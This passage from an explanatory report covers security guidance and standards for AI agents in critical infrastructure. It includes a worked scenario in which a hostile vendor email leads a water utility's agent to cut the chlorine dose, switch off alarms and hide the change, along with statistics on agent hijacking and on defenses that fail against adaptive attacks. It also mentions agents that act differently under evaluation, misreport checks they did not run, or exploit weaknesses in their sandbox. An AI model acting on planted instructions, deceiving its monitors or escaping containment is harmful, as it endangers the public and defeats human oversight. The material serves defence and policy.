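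A good record in a pilot project shows that an agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but not that it can resist an attack, since probably nobody attacked the pilot. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. They admit that current tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Much of the protection therefore has to come from limits outside the model.

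### Approval, logs and reversal

The agencies want a person to approve in advance each action whose failure would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring agreement from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from several agents and a person for high-stakes actions. If the agents all use the same model, the same hidden text may mislead all of them, so their agreement could provide little protection.

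Logs should record which tools an agent used, what it read, what it decided and how its permissions changed. The agent must not be able to write to the logs, and a person must approve any request to delete them. The agencies also want independent monitoring that compares an agent's own reports with other records. If an agent reports that it checked a pump's sensor but the pump system has no record of a query, something is wrong. A busy agent's full logs are long and repetitive, and the agencies acknowledge that the important entries are hard to find.

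To be able to undo an agent's change, an operator has to save the old value first. The operator also has to keep an earlier version of the agent to go back to if a new one misbehaves. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or supplying water that people have already drunk. The agencies therefore tell organizations to sort an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match.

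### A planted instruction at a water utility

Vendors already offer agents to water utilities. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* presents the views of one vendor, Xylem Vue, whose agents coordinate business systems while people validate critical decisions. A utility could connect such an agent much less carefully.

Suppose a water utility's agent reads maintenance tickets and vendor email, and can change the dosing controller's chlorine target, or setpoint, which is 1.5 milligrams per liter. US rules for water from rivers and lakes don't allow the chlorine level in water entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 milligrams per liter for more than four hours, because germs could survive.

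An attacker breaks into the mailbox of a company that services the utility's chlorine sensors. At 2 a.m. the attacker replies to an old message about a faulty sensor, hiding instructions in the reply for the agent to lower the setpoint to 0.1, turn off the low-chlorine alarm and close any related tickets.

Here are two ways the utility could have set up the agent. The particular numbers are illustrations, since the agencies do not give any.

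| | Broad access | Following the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Uses an engineer's login, with a permanent password | Each agent has its own account, and credentials expire after each task |
| Vendor email | The agent that reads it can also change settings | One agent reads it and fills in a short form; another drafts requests |
| Setpoint | Agent can enter any value | Agent can only request a value from 1.2 to 1.8, and an engineer decides |
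| Alarms | Agent can change them | Agent has no access |
| Speed | No limit | 20 actions an hour |
| Logs | Agent can delete entries | Agent cannot write to them |
| Undoing a change | Staff have to find out the old values | System saves every old value |

With broad access, the agent lowers the setpoint within seconds of reading the email, then turns off the alarm and closes the tickets. At one action every two seconds, it has time for 900 actions if an engineer notices after 30 minutes, and 14,400 if nobody notices until the morning shift eight hours later.

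The count is an upper limit, because some systems respond slowly and many of the actions would be harmless. One wrong setpoint is enough to endanger people, and the agent could use the other 899 actions to hide the change, send documents to the attacker or interfere with other systems. Turning off the alarm may be the most harmful of these. Treated water often spends hours in a tank before it reaches homes, so a utility that notices the change after 30 minutes can probably still correct the dose, but after eight hours it may be too late. If the agent has not deleted the logs, the engineers also have to sort through up to 900 entries under a colleague's name.

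In the design that follows the guidance, the agent that reads the email may still be fooled and put "set chlorine to 0.1" on its form. The second agent turns this into a request, but ordinary software detects that 0.1 is outside the permitted range, suspends both agents and alerts the engineer on duty. By then the agents have taken perhaps three actions and have not changed the setpoint. Even if the suspension failed, the speed limit would allow only 10 actions in half an hour, none of which could change the dose or the alarm.

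A more patient attacker might ask for 1.2, which is within the range, so the request goes to the engineer with the vendor's email and a reading from a second sensor. If the engineer approves it without looking, the fixed range still protects customers, because the water has enough chlorine under normal conditions. Engineers have to choose the range carefully, because water with more organic matter uses up chlorine faster.

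Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* describes the "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that an agent should have no more than two high-risk capabilities in one session. One is processing text from outsiders. In the version that Meta published in 2025, the others are access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The broad-access agent in the comparison has all three, so it breaks the rule.

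Closing an AI agent's program at 2:30 a.m. may not cancel a setpoint change the agent has scheduled for 3 a.m. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, written after Charlotte Water in North Carolina presented its AI framework, addresses this problem. A utility should test its stop command while tasks are still queued.

The safer design is somewhat less convenient for the utility, because requests wait until morning if no engineer is on duty at night. This delay is acceptable for chlorine, since the existing controller keeps maintaining the old setpoint. Under a strict reading of the guidance, the utility would not connect the agent to dosing at all, because dosing is not a low-risk task.

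### Whether people read what they approve

The agencies rely heavily on human approval but do not say how many requests one person can handle. They do warn that agents "can outpace human monitoring capability". In a blog post that New Business republished, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said that agents may act faster than people can "meaningfully review".

An engineer who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need 7.5 hours to review the 900 actions the agent takes in half an hour. If only setpoint changes need approval, and there are four a day, the engineer can spend five minutes on each, or 20 minutes a day.

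In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably correct, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient, but the habit can lead a doctor to dismiss an important alert too. This evidence concerns doctors and much older software, so it does not show how often a plant engineer would approve an agent's bad request, but it is a good reason not to assume that an engineer who clicks to approve a request has checked it carefully.

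An engineer can also read a request carefully and still make the wrong decision, because the agent writes the request and a hijacked agent may give a plausible reason for it. Engineers need to see the original email and a measurement that did not come through the agent. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, Newton also advises water utilities to train staff to question a model's output.

The NCSC wants organizations to decide before launch who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. It also wants those people to have the power and the incentive to intervene. The incentive matters because an engineer whose manager complains about every delay is likely to start approving everything.

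According to DIGIT, later NCSC advice distinguishes three arrangements: people approve an agent's actions beforehand, watch it and step in when necessary, or let it work without review. Watching might be enough for an agent that files tickets, but it is too slow for one that could take hundreds of harmful actions before anyone reacts, unless automatic limits restrict those actions.

The agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval. A utility could test human approval cheaply by occasionally sending its engineers requests they should reject and counting how many they approve. If they approve many, the utility should reduce the number of approval requests engineers receive or stop letting the agent take the type of action being approved.

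### What small operators can afford

The agencies give no cost estimates. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. Attackers have recently targeted small utilities, as Water Online's *Who's Watching The PLCs?* points out. But a utility without security staff cannot run its own system of cryptographic keys, several independent monitors and regular mock attacks.

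Large companies are struggling as well. Crowell & Moring cites the research firm Gartner, which predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Gartner also reports that only 13 percent of organizations think they have adequate governance for their agents. That figure is self-reported, but few companies have a motive to understate how well they govern.

Some of the most effective measures cost little because they mostly involve changing settings rather than buying products. A small utility can give the agent its own account, remove its ability to send email, block its access to the control system and set fixed limits in the existing controller. The vendor has to provide the other measures.

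The agencies do not rank their recommendations, but an appendix lists measures that should be in place before any agent starts work. They include strong authentication, least privilege, expiring credentials and a tested plan for incidents. A utility that lacks these is fairly clearly not ready to adopt an agent.

Under an even shorter NCSC test, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its operator cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would rule out nearly all agents, since the agencies themselves describe agents' decisions as opaque. Containment is a more practical standard for a small utility. An engineer may not know why an agent requested less chlorine but can prevent it from changing the dose.

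### Voluntary and general advice

The guidance is voluntary. The NSA "encouraged" organizations to adopt its measures, and CISA told them to "read and implement" it. The agencies describe the material as "of a general nature" and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

Several law firms nevertheless advised companies to take the guidance seriously. Mayer Brown expects it may influence regulators and industry standards. The National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), by lawyers at Polsinelli, suggests that such guidance could help establish a duty of care. If a utility's agent harmed customers, the customers' lawyers could point out that six agencies had warned against giving agents broad access. Crowell & Moring thinks the guidance may shape what the US government requires when it buys AI. Congress has told the Defense Department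 to base its security requirements for AI on existing documents as far as feasible.

These predictions come from firms that sell compliance advice. A court or regulator would also find parts of the guidance hard to apply. It makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them, so in almost any lawsuit the company could point to some it followed and the plaintiff to others it ignored.

The agencies want organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature, but the law firm Mayer Brown suggests weighing the recommendations against other business priorities and the pace of innovation. Mayer Brown's approach is sensible for a company that uses an agent to write marketing copy. A water utility has much less reason to compromise, because its customers would bear most of the harm and usually cannot switch to another supplier.

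Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* criticizes the guidance as too general, arguing that the agencies' admission about unreliable tests shows that "general guidance has inherent limits". It recommends Forrester's own framework of 39 controls, which requires human approval for irreversible actions. Forrester profits if companies adopt that framework, but the criticism is fair. The agencies do not say how soon a credential should expire, how quickly a stop command should work or how long to keep logs. An auditor cannot easily check whether a company's input filtering is "robust".

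The guidance sets no numerical limits, which makes sense because a limit that suits a bank may be wrong for a water utility. The agencies instead recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that organizations can use to work out their own limits. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as unsafe drinking water. They then identify commands that could cause those losses, such as lowering the chlorine setpoint when the water contains a lot of organic matter, and decide what must prevent each command. This gives a utility specific rules, but the analysis takes time and expertise that small utilities often lack.

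The agencies have since added more detail separately. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on live monitoring and ways to halt an agent. It has also published guidance on the "harness", or the scaffolding around a model, announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

On August 20, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorized, the NCSC issued interim advice that is more specific than the spring guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organizations to block an agent's network connections by default where possible, allowing only those the agent needs, and to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, and notes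 that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox that contains it.

Rajeev Raghunarayan, an executive at the security company Averlon, told Information Security Buzz that network access "deserves equal attention" alongside identity and permissions, because an agent may download tools or code to solve a problem. The NCSC addressed its August advice to small and medium organizations as well as large ones, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. The agency is preparing formal guidance to replace that advice.

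## Technical standards and tests of agent security, 2025 to 2026

Technical standards turn principles such as least privilege into requirements specific enough to build and test. For an AI agent, they can specify which computer should refuse a request and what evidence an auditor should ask for. NIST started several such documents for agents in 2025 and 2026, but the main ones were still drafts or plans in December 2026. Meanwhile, researchers had tested agents and produced figures that operators can already use.

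### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In January 2026 NIST's AI center asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, both in development and in use. Replies were due by March 9, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The center didn't wait for them. On February 17 it launched a wider program, which it described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The program has three strands, set out in more detail in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026):

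- **Standards:** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also tries to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
- **Protocols:** a protocol is an agreed format in which programs exchange requests. NIST looks for obstacles that keep agents and tools from working together, and the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source protocols.
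- **Research:** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could help buyers compare products.

The center wants to make agents safe, get companies to adopt them quickly, and secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims can conflict. For example, a strict identity check protects a water utility but makes an agent slower to install.

The center planned to hold listening sessions from April on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that early participants might shape the standards before buyers and bank supervisors began to rely on them. That is good advice for a large bank with staff to send, but few small water utilities can spare anyone, so the standards may end up fitting banks better.

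### What NIST has finished

The most directly useful documents for an auditor would be NIST's planned overlays to Special Publication 800-53, its catalog of more than a thousand security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, also from NIST, explains that an overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, fills in the details and adds explanations.

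NIST proposed five SP 800-53 control overlays in August 2025: for AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, for predictive AI. On October 20, NIST renamed the project to match the president's order on terminology. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals that day.

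| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control catalog, SP 800-53 | Final, but not specific to AI |
| Overlays for single agents and groups of agents | Proposed, with no draft text |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline |
| Agent identity and authorization | Draft concept paper and blog posts; practice guide planned |
| Protection of login tokens, IR 8587 | Draft |
| Names for attacks on AI and defenses against them, SP 2400-102 | Draft, open for comment until December 18 |

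NIST (2026) released the last of these on November 9, with a new index of attacks on agents. Common names for attacks matter because a buyer cannot compare two vendors' test results if one counts an attack as "data poisoning" and the other counts the same attack as "prompt injection".

Operators still have standards during the delay, because the finished catalog applies to any computer system. But each operator has to work out how a control written for people and ordinary programs applies to an agent, and two auditors may disagree.

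### How an agent proves who it is

Work on agent identity is further along. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples from commercial products. They asked how to identify an agent, how it should prove its identity, who may grant it access, and how to trace its actions to a person. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

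Most of the necessary parts already exist. The water utility's maintenance agent could use them as follows:

1. The utility creates an account for the agent and records who is responsible for it. A standard called SCIM can create the account in several systems at once and, just as usefully, remove it from all of them.
2. When the agent starts, it receives a cryptographic identity that shows which program it is. SPIFFE, a framework that companies already use for ordinary software, can provide this.
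3. An engineer asks the agent to draft a repair order. A server that follows OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, issues a token stating what the agent may do and for how long.
4. The agent presents the token to the work-order system, which checks it, applies the utility's rules, and logs both the agent and the engineer.

An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief would also need the key. Other extensions can limit a token to one particular action or reduce the agent's rights when it passes work to another agent.

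Many companies skip these steps. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo based partly on responses to the concept paper, describes people giving agents their own passwords and developers leaving permanent keys in configuration files and logs. It also warns that some agents can ask the user for a password directly.

Booth and colleagues asked two hard questions that remain open: how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and what should happen to an agent's permissions when it gains a new tool. They limited the project to agents inside an organization, which leaves out a supplier's agent that contacts a utility's agent. Their three possible test cases are office work, security analysis and software development, none of them industrial. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*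 still described the project as potential. The center had published a summary of the responses and was taking further comments.

### One control, for a person and for an agent

Access enforcement, control AC-3 in the catalog, requires a system to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". In plainer words, somebody decides who may do what, and the computer then refuses everything else. The wording covers agents already. The details that an overlay would have to supply are different, as in this illustration for a utility's work-order system:

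| | Engineer | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Own account and security key | Own account, linked to the engineer who gave it the task |
| Permission | May edit orders for any pump | May draft an order for the pump in the current task |
| Duration | Until the engineer changes jobs | Until the task ends |
| Check | At login and when opening a record | At every use of a tool |
| Reason to reduce access | Leave or a new job | A new tool or model, or reading text from outsiders |
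| Auditor's test | Log in as a clerk and try to approve an order | Send a forbidden order from the agent's account, without using the model |

The auditor leaves the model out of the test because it might decline the forbidden order one day and submit it another. The work-order system should reject that order every time, whatever the model does, and the auditor can record a repeatable rejection as a pass. The methods in NIST's companion guide to the catalog also work here. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system.

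To reduce the agent's access after it reads outside text, the system has to track where that text went. Booth and colleagues list this tracking as an area they want to explore. With it, the utility could let the agent send email during most tasks but block email during any task in which the agent has opened a supplier's manual.

Several readers raised a limit of access enforcement in comments on the post by Fisher and Galluzzo. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools, data sources and helpers until its work no longer matches what anyone approved, even though each step was allowed. An agent with permission to draft orders could draft 200 useless ones, so the utility also needs limits on quantity and content. Those limits depend on knowledge of the plant that a general catalog cannot contain.

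### What industrial standards add

Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, the operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and lists all connections between zones, called conduits. Each zone gets a target security level. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, and levels 3 and 4 against attackers who know industrial systems and have more resources.

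The level affects whether the standard's access rules cover an agent. At level 1, part 3-3 of the series requires a control system to be able to enforce permissions for human users. Level 2 extends this requirement to software and devices. A plant's control system could therefore meet level 1 without enforcing permissions for an agent's account. Level 4 adds approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process.

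Part 3-3 also requires that security measures not interfere with a plant's essential functions. In a pumping station, the system has to block the agent without stopping the control-room worker from starting a pump, whereas in an office, locking everyone out is often an acceptable response to an attack.

The security levels are poorly suited to prompt injection because they rate attackers by skill and resources, and planting an instruction in an email takes little of either. If an agent reads email and also has an account in a level 3 zone, anyone who can email it may be able to influence equipment that the operator has protected against attackers with specialist skills. The safest way to apply the standard is to put the agent in the same zone as the least trusted text it reads, and to design the conduit to the plant for traffic from that zone.

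### The US tests of hijacked agents

NIST uses the terms "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" for cases where an agent obeys a planted instruction. Standards describe which defenses to build, but only tests can show how often this happens.

In January 2025 NIST's center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The center used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and consumer environments with email, travel bookings, workplace chat and banking. The agent receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, reads material that contains a hostile instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

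The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. Specialists from the US and UK institutes then designed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used while designing it. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* concludes that tests have to adapt to the model. A vendor that reported only the 11 percent figure would accurately describe the results for a fixed set of attacks but understate the risk to its customers from attackers who adapt.

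The institute also repeated the attacks, because a model can respond differently each time. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent over 25 attempts, a result that Weights & Biases also highlights in *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The institute released its version of the test software as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so operators and vendors can run similar tests.

These results are weak evidence of how secure agents would be in industrial plants. An agent that summarizes alarms reads short, standardized messages, which leave less room for malicious text than email does. But a mistake there could do more harm than a wrong travel booking. An operator would have to add its own tasks to the tests, such as reading a pump manual and requesting a setpoint change, and run them against simulated controllers.

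### DeepSeek and US models

The choice of model greatly affects an agent's security. In September 2025, NIST's center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the US frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

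An operator can't judge from the ratio alone how safe the better models are, since 12 times could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent. The center also has a mission to promote US technology, which is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the comparison. The models on both sides now have successors.

Still, the result matters for infrastructure because a plant can download DeepSeek's models and run them on its own computers, without a permanent connection to a vendor's cloud. The December 2025 OT principles recommend asking vendors for that kind of independence. An operator that follows this advice without also testing the model could end up with an agent that is much easier to hijack.

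### Larger tests and stronger defenses

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

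These rates are far below the 81 percent of January 2025, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the contest counted every attempt, including clumsy ones by beginners, while the institute reported its best attack. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack, so operators can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will solve the problem.

Defenses added around a model have often performed worse than their developers reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

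Designs that do not rely on the model to recognize an attack look more promising. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests such a design. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any use that breaks a written policy. On AgentDojo, the system completed 77 percent of tasks with guarantees against certain attacks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defense.

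The loss of 7 percentage points of usefulness seems small for a utility. But the guarantees are only as good as the policy, which somebody at the utility has to write. The design also works better for tasks the agent can plan in advance than for tasks where each step depends on what it has just read, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

### Why a low rate can still be too high

Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

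1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the contest's lowest success rate, 0.5 percent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.995^100) of succeeding at least once. With 139 emails, the chance passes 50 percent. An AI agent can write the emails, and sending them costs almost nothing.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
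| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The formula can overstate the danger because real attempts are not fully independent. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic (2025) reported that single attempts using a set of strong attacks built by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The formula predicts 38 percent after 10 attempts and 99 percent after 100, but the measured rates were 34 and 63 percent. It also predicts that the US institute's average of 57 percent would rise to nearly 100 percent after 25 attempts, but the average reached only 80 percent.

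This is probably because an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. If an attack almost always works on a model in one situation and almost never in another, repeating it achieves little in either. A result of 63 percent is still poor for an agent that controls anything important. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than one who repeats the same attack.

An attacker can also spread attempts across operators. If 1,000 utilities use the same agent, the attacker could send each of them one email. At a 0.5 percent success rate, about five agents would follow the instruction, and each utility would see only one odd message. Sharing reports of failed attempts would help, since a failed attempt at one utility may be the only warning another gets.

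An operator can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose the utility notices one in five failed attempts and can then shut the attacker out for good. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the attacker's overall chance drops to about 2.5 percent, however many emails the attacker was prepared to send. This works only if the utility blocks the attack itself and not just the sender's address, because a new address is free.

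Low attack success rates are hard to verify. If a vendor makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. This upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. A buyer should ask how many attempts the vendor made, whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product, and whether the agent had the same tools it will have at the plant.

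Even a good answer covers only one version of the model and the attacks known at the time. An operator should assume that someone will eventually hijack an agent that reads outside text every day for years, and should choose its permissions accordingly. A fixed chlorine limit in the existing controller, for example, stays equally effective no matter how many times attackers try.

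## Binding rules in the United States

Most operators that give an AI agent too much access are ignoring advice but breaking no law. Several US rules, however, already limit which accounts and programs may use a control system, a payment system or a patient's records. Few of these rules mention AI, but they apply to an agent because of the equipment it runs on, the information it reads or the harm it does.

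### When the grid rules cover an agent

The electricity sector has the most detailed rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them as its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards bind companies that own or run parts of the high-voltage grid, but they don't cover most of the local lines that bring power to homes.

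NERC's standards cover any programmable device, including its software and data, whose failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. Companies group these devices into systems and rate each system's possible impact on the grid as high, medium or low. Systems at large control centers are mostly rated high, those at the biggest power plants and substations are rated medium, and the rest are rated low. Most of the duties apply only to systems rated high or medium.

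Suppose a transmission company rents an agent from a software firm, and the agent's model runs in its developer's data center. The agent's status depends on its job:

| What the agent does | Status under the CIP standards |
|---|---|
| Summarizes weather reports for the budget office | Outside the standards |
| Reads diagrams of the control center's network to plan maintenance | Not a covered device, but the diagrams are protected information |
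| Tells control-room staff which line to switch off next | Probably covered if staff act on the advice within minutes |
| Opens circuit breakers through its own account | Covered |

If the agent opens breakers, the company server that runs the agent's software is a covered device. Read literally, the definition also includes the developer's computers, because anyone who tampered with the model could open a breaker. The company would then have to control who enters the developer's data center and keep records of how the machines there are set up. A cloud provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to allow that.

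Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* says the people who drafted the requirements considered only on-site systems. As a result, the requirements come close to banning rented models from directly controlling important parts of the grid, although nobody designed them as AI policy. They are stricter than the December 2025 advice on AI in industrial control, and companies that break them can face penalties. They also give companies a reason to download a model and run it themselves, but some downloadable models have been much easier to hijack than the leading rented ones.

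In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) updated the standards for virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer that can share one physical machine. It approved 11 modified standards and 22 new or changed definitions. The changes should make it easier for a company to run an agent on its own shared servers, but they don't solve the problem of an outside provider's data center.

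The new standards let a company depart from some requirements that its system cannot meet, but the company must still reduce the risk another way. A company could be tempted to use this exception for an agent platform that lacks a security feature. FERC (2026) therefore told NERC to develop criteria for the exception, make companies report when they use it, and send the commission yearly totals.

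### Access, updates and suppliers

The standard CIP-004-7 governs who may log in to high- and medium-impact systems or see protected information about them. Before granting someone access to such a system, a company must check seven years of the person's criminal history, train them and record the approval. It must also check every quarter that active accounts match those records, and remove access within 24 hours when someone leaves.

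These duties concern individuals, and an agent has no criminal history to check. The sensible reading is that an employee must be responsible for the agent's account, and that the supplier's staff need approval if they can see what the agent reads. Encryption helps less here than with ordinary cloud storage, because a rented model normally has to read data such as network diagrams unencrypted. With cloud storage, a company can encrypt the diagrams and keep the key, so that the provider's staff cannot use them.

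In their report on the 2026 CIP audits, FERC staff flagged AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Ampyx Cyber advises utilities on these rules, so it benefits if they worry about audits. Still, the FERC report is the clearest sign that federal auditors already apply the existing standards to AI.

The standards cover changes to a model less well. Under CIP-010, a company must keep a baseline for each covered system, listing the system's operating system, installed programs, open network ports and security updates. Staff must approve any change to the baseline and, for high-impact systems, check for unapproved changes every 35 days. When a developer replaces a rented model with a newer version, every item in the baseline can stay the same. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a utility's change process may therefore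 never detect the new version, even if the agent behaves differently.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* raises the related question of which updates should make a company reconsider an agent's access or a system's impact rating. Adding a tool clearly should, because a tool that sends commands can make an office assistant part of a control system. But a company can respond to a new model only if its contract guarantees notice.

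CIP-013, the supply-chain standard, doesn't guarantee such a contract, because it doesn't cover the terms a supplier finally accepts. It requires companies to plan how they will ask suppliers of high- and medium-impact systems to report security incidents, disclose known weaknesses and prove that software is genuine. The transmission company's supplier is the software firm, which in turn has the contract with the model's developer. CIP-013 doesn't require either the firm or the developer to report that the model has started to give dangerous advice.

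Another standard, CIP-005, is more useful against a misbehaving agent. At control centers and other well-connected sites, the company must be able to see and cut off a supplier's active remote connections, including those between two machines. It must also require a second proof of identity, such as a code or security key, but only for remote sessions that a person starts, so the rule may not cover an agent that connects on its own.

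Requirements for lower-rated sites are moving closer to those for higher-rated ones. CIP-003-9, which took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), extends controls on suppliers' remote access to cover low-impact systems. FERC (2026) has also approved its eventual successor, CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for the same systems. A single low-impact site matters little to the grid, but an attacker who hijacked the same agent at hundreds of wind and solar farms could do serious damage.

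### What NERC says about AI

No CIP standard has requirements specifically for AI. According to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC said in comments to the Department of Energy that AI can support the operation, planning and security of the grid, and promised to monitor the risks.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) examines whether the standards still provide enough basic protection. The risks it considers include AI and cloud computing, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Buchanan (2026), a NERC manager. In a passage quoted by the American Public Power Association, the roadmap finds that a growing share of the grid's operational technology is outside the standards for high- and medium-impact systems, "representing a security risk".

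NERC is also exploring a parallel set of standards, the "100-series", for cloud services and other systems run by third parties. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes it as a more flexible approach that could change how companies prepare for audits and write contracts. The new standards could also remove the accidental near-ban on rented AI models in grid control. NERC would then have to decide what those models may do.

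### Pipelines, banks and hospitals

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing security directives to major pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021. The companies must separate office systems from operational technology, so that a break-in in one doesn't stop the other, and must report incidents to CISA within 24 hours. An AI agent with accounts on both sides could undo that separation. The directives last about a year at a time, and TSA proposed permanent rules in November 2024.

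Banks have to notify their federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident. The rule defines an incident as an event that actually harms a system or its information, whether or not an attacker caused it. If an agent deletes payment records by mistake and customers can't access their money, the bank probably has to report it. Bank supervisors can also examine some of the companies that provide computing services to banks, a power that most other US regulators lack.

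The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, comes unusually close to naming agents because it requires hospitals to limit access to electronic patient records to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. Hospitals must also track users individually and sign a contract with any supplier that handles the records, which makes the supplier answerable under the law too. But the rule protects health information, so an agent that turned off an operating room's ventilation would endanger patients without necessarily breaking it.

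### Weak federal powers over water

A 2018 law requires drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and write an emergency plan. Every five years, they must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both. The law sets no minimum security measures, and most community water systems are too small for it to cover. A covered utility could give an AI agent an engineer's login and control over the chlorine dose, mention the risk in its assessment, and still comply.

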